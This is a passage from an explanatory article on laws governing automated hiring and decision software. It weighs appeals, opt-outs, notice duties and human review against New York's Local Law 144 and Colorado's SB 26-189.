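An appeal can correct individual mistakes. If 10% of the rejected applicants appeal and the reviewer judges every case perfectly, 10 of the 100 rejected suitable applicants get another chance. All 10 would come from group B. The employer could notice this pattern only if it recorded each applicant's group and looked at the results, and otherwise it would keep using the same model.

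Opting out beforehand has the same limit and may be uncommon, since website visitors rarely use opt-out links. Applicants who opt out are assessed by people instead of software, and those people may have their own biases, like those in the ban-the-box experiment.

The best argument for requiring notice is its effect on the employer. Francis and Gluck point out that a business has to work out which data goes into its software, and how that data affects the results, before it can write the notice. Businesses that buy software may have to demand these details from the supplier. An employer that discovers this way that its software relies on postcodes might plausibly remove them, even if no applicant reads the notice. However, the rules do not require employers to act on what they find.

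Human review has weaknesses too. EPIC cites an experiment by Eric Bogert and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied more on algorithms than on other people's opinions as tasks became harder. This isn't necessarily overreliance, since following a good algorithm on a hard task is sensible. EPIC's examples from health insurance are more troubling. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims without reading them, and the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm when ending patients' rehabilitation care.

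Neither practice would count as human involvement under California's tests if the reviewers read nothing else or could not disagree. This is hard to detect because an outsider sees only that a doctor or a recruiter approved the decision. A business that wrongly believes its reviewers pass the tests also will not send out the notices that might prompt someone to complain.

New York City has already had this problem with Local Law 144, its transparency law for automated hiring tools. The law covers a tool if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports research cited by EPIC found that this test effectively lets employers decide whether the law covers them, and that officials struggle to identify which employers should be complying. EPIC expects the same in California. New York's experience is a good reason to doubt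 that every covered employer will comply, but it does not show whether notices reduce discrimination when employers send them.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, will offer a closer comparison when it takes effect, also on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, if the output materially influences the result. It does not exempt small companies or non-profits, and it covers insurance, public benefits and some price differences. People will have no general right to opt out beforehand, but a business must explain an adverse decision without being asked, and people can have factual errors in the data corrected. If the furniture chain's recruiter rejected Ana in Denver because of a low ranking, the chain would have to tell her what part the software played.
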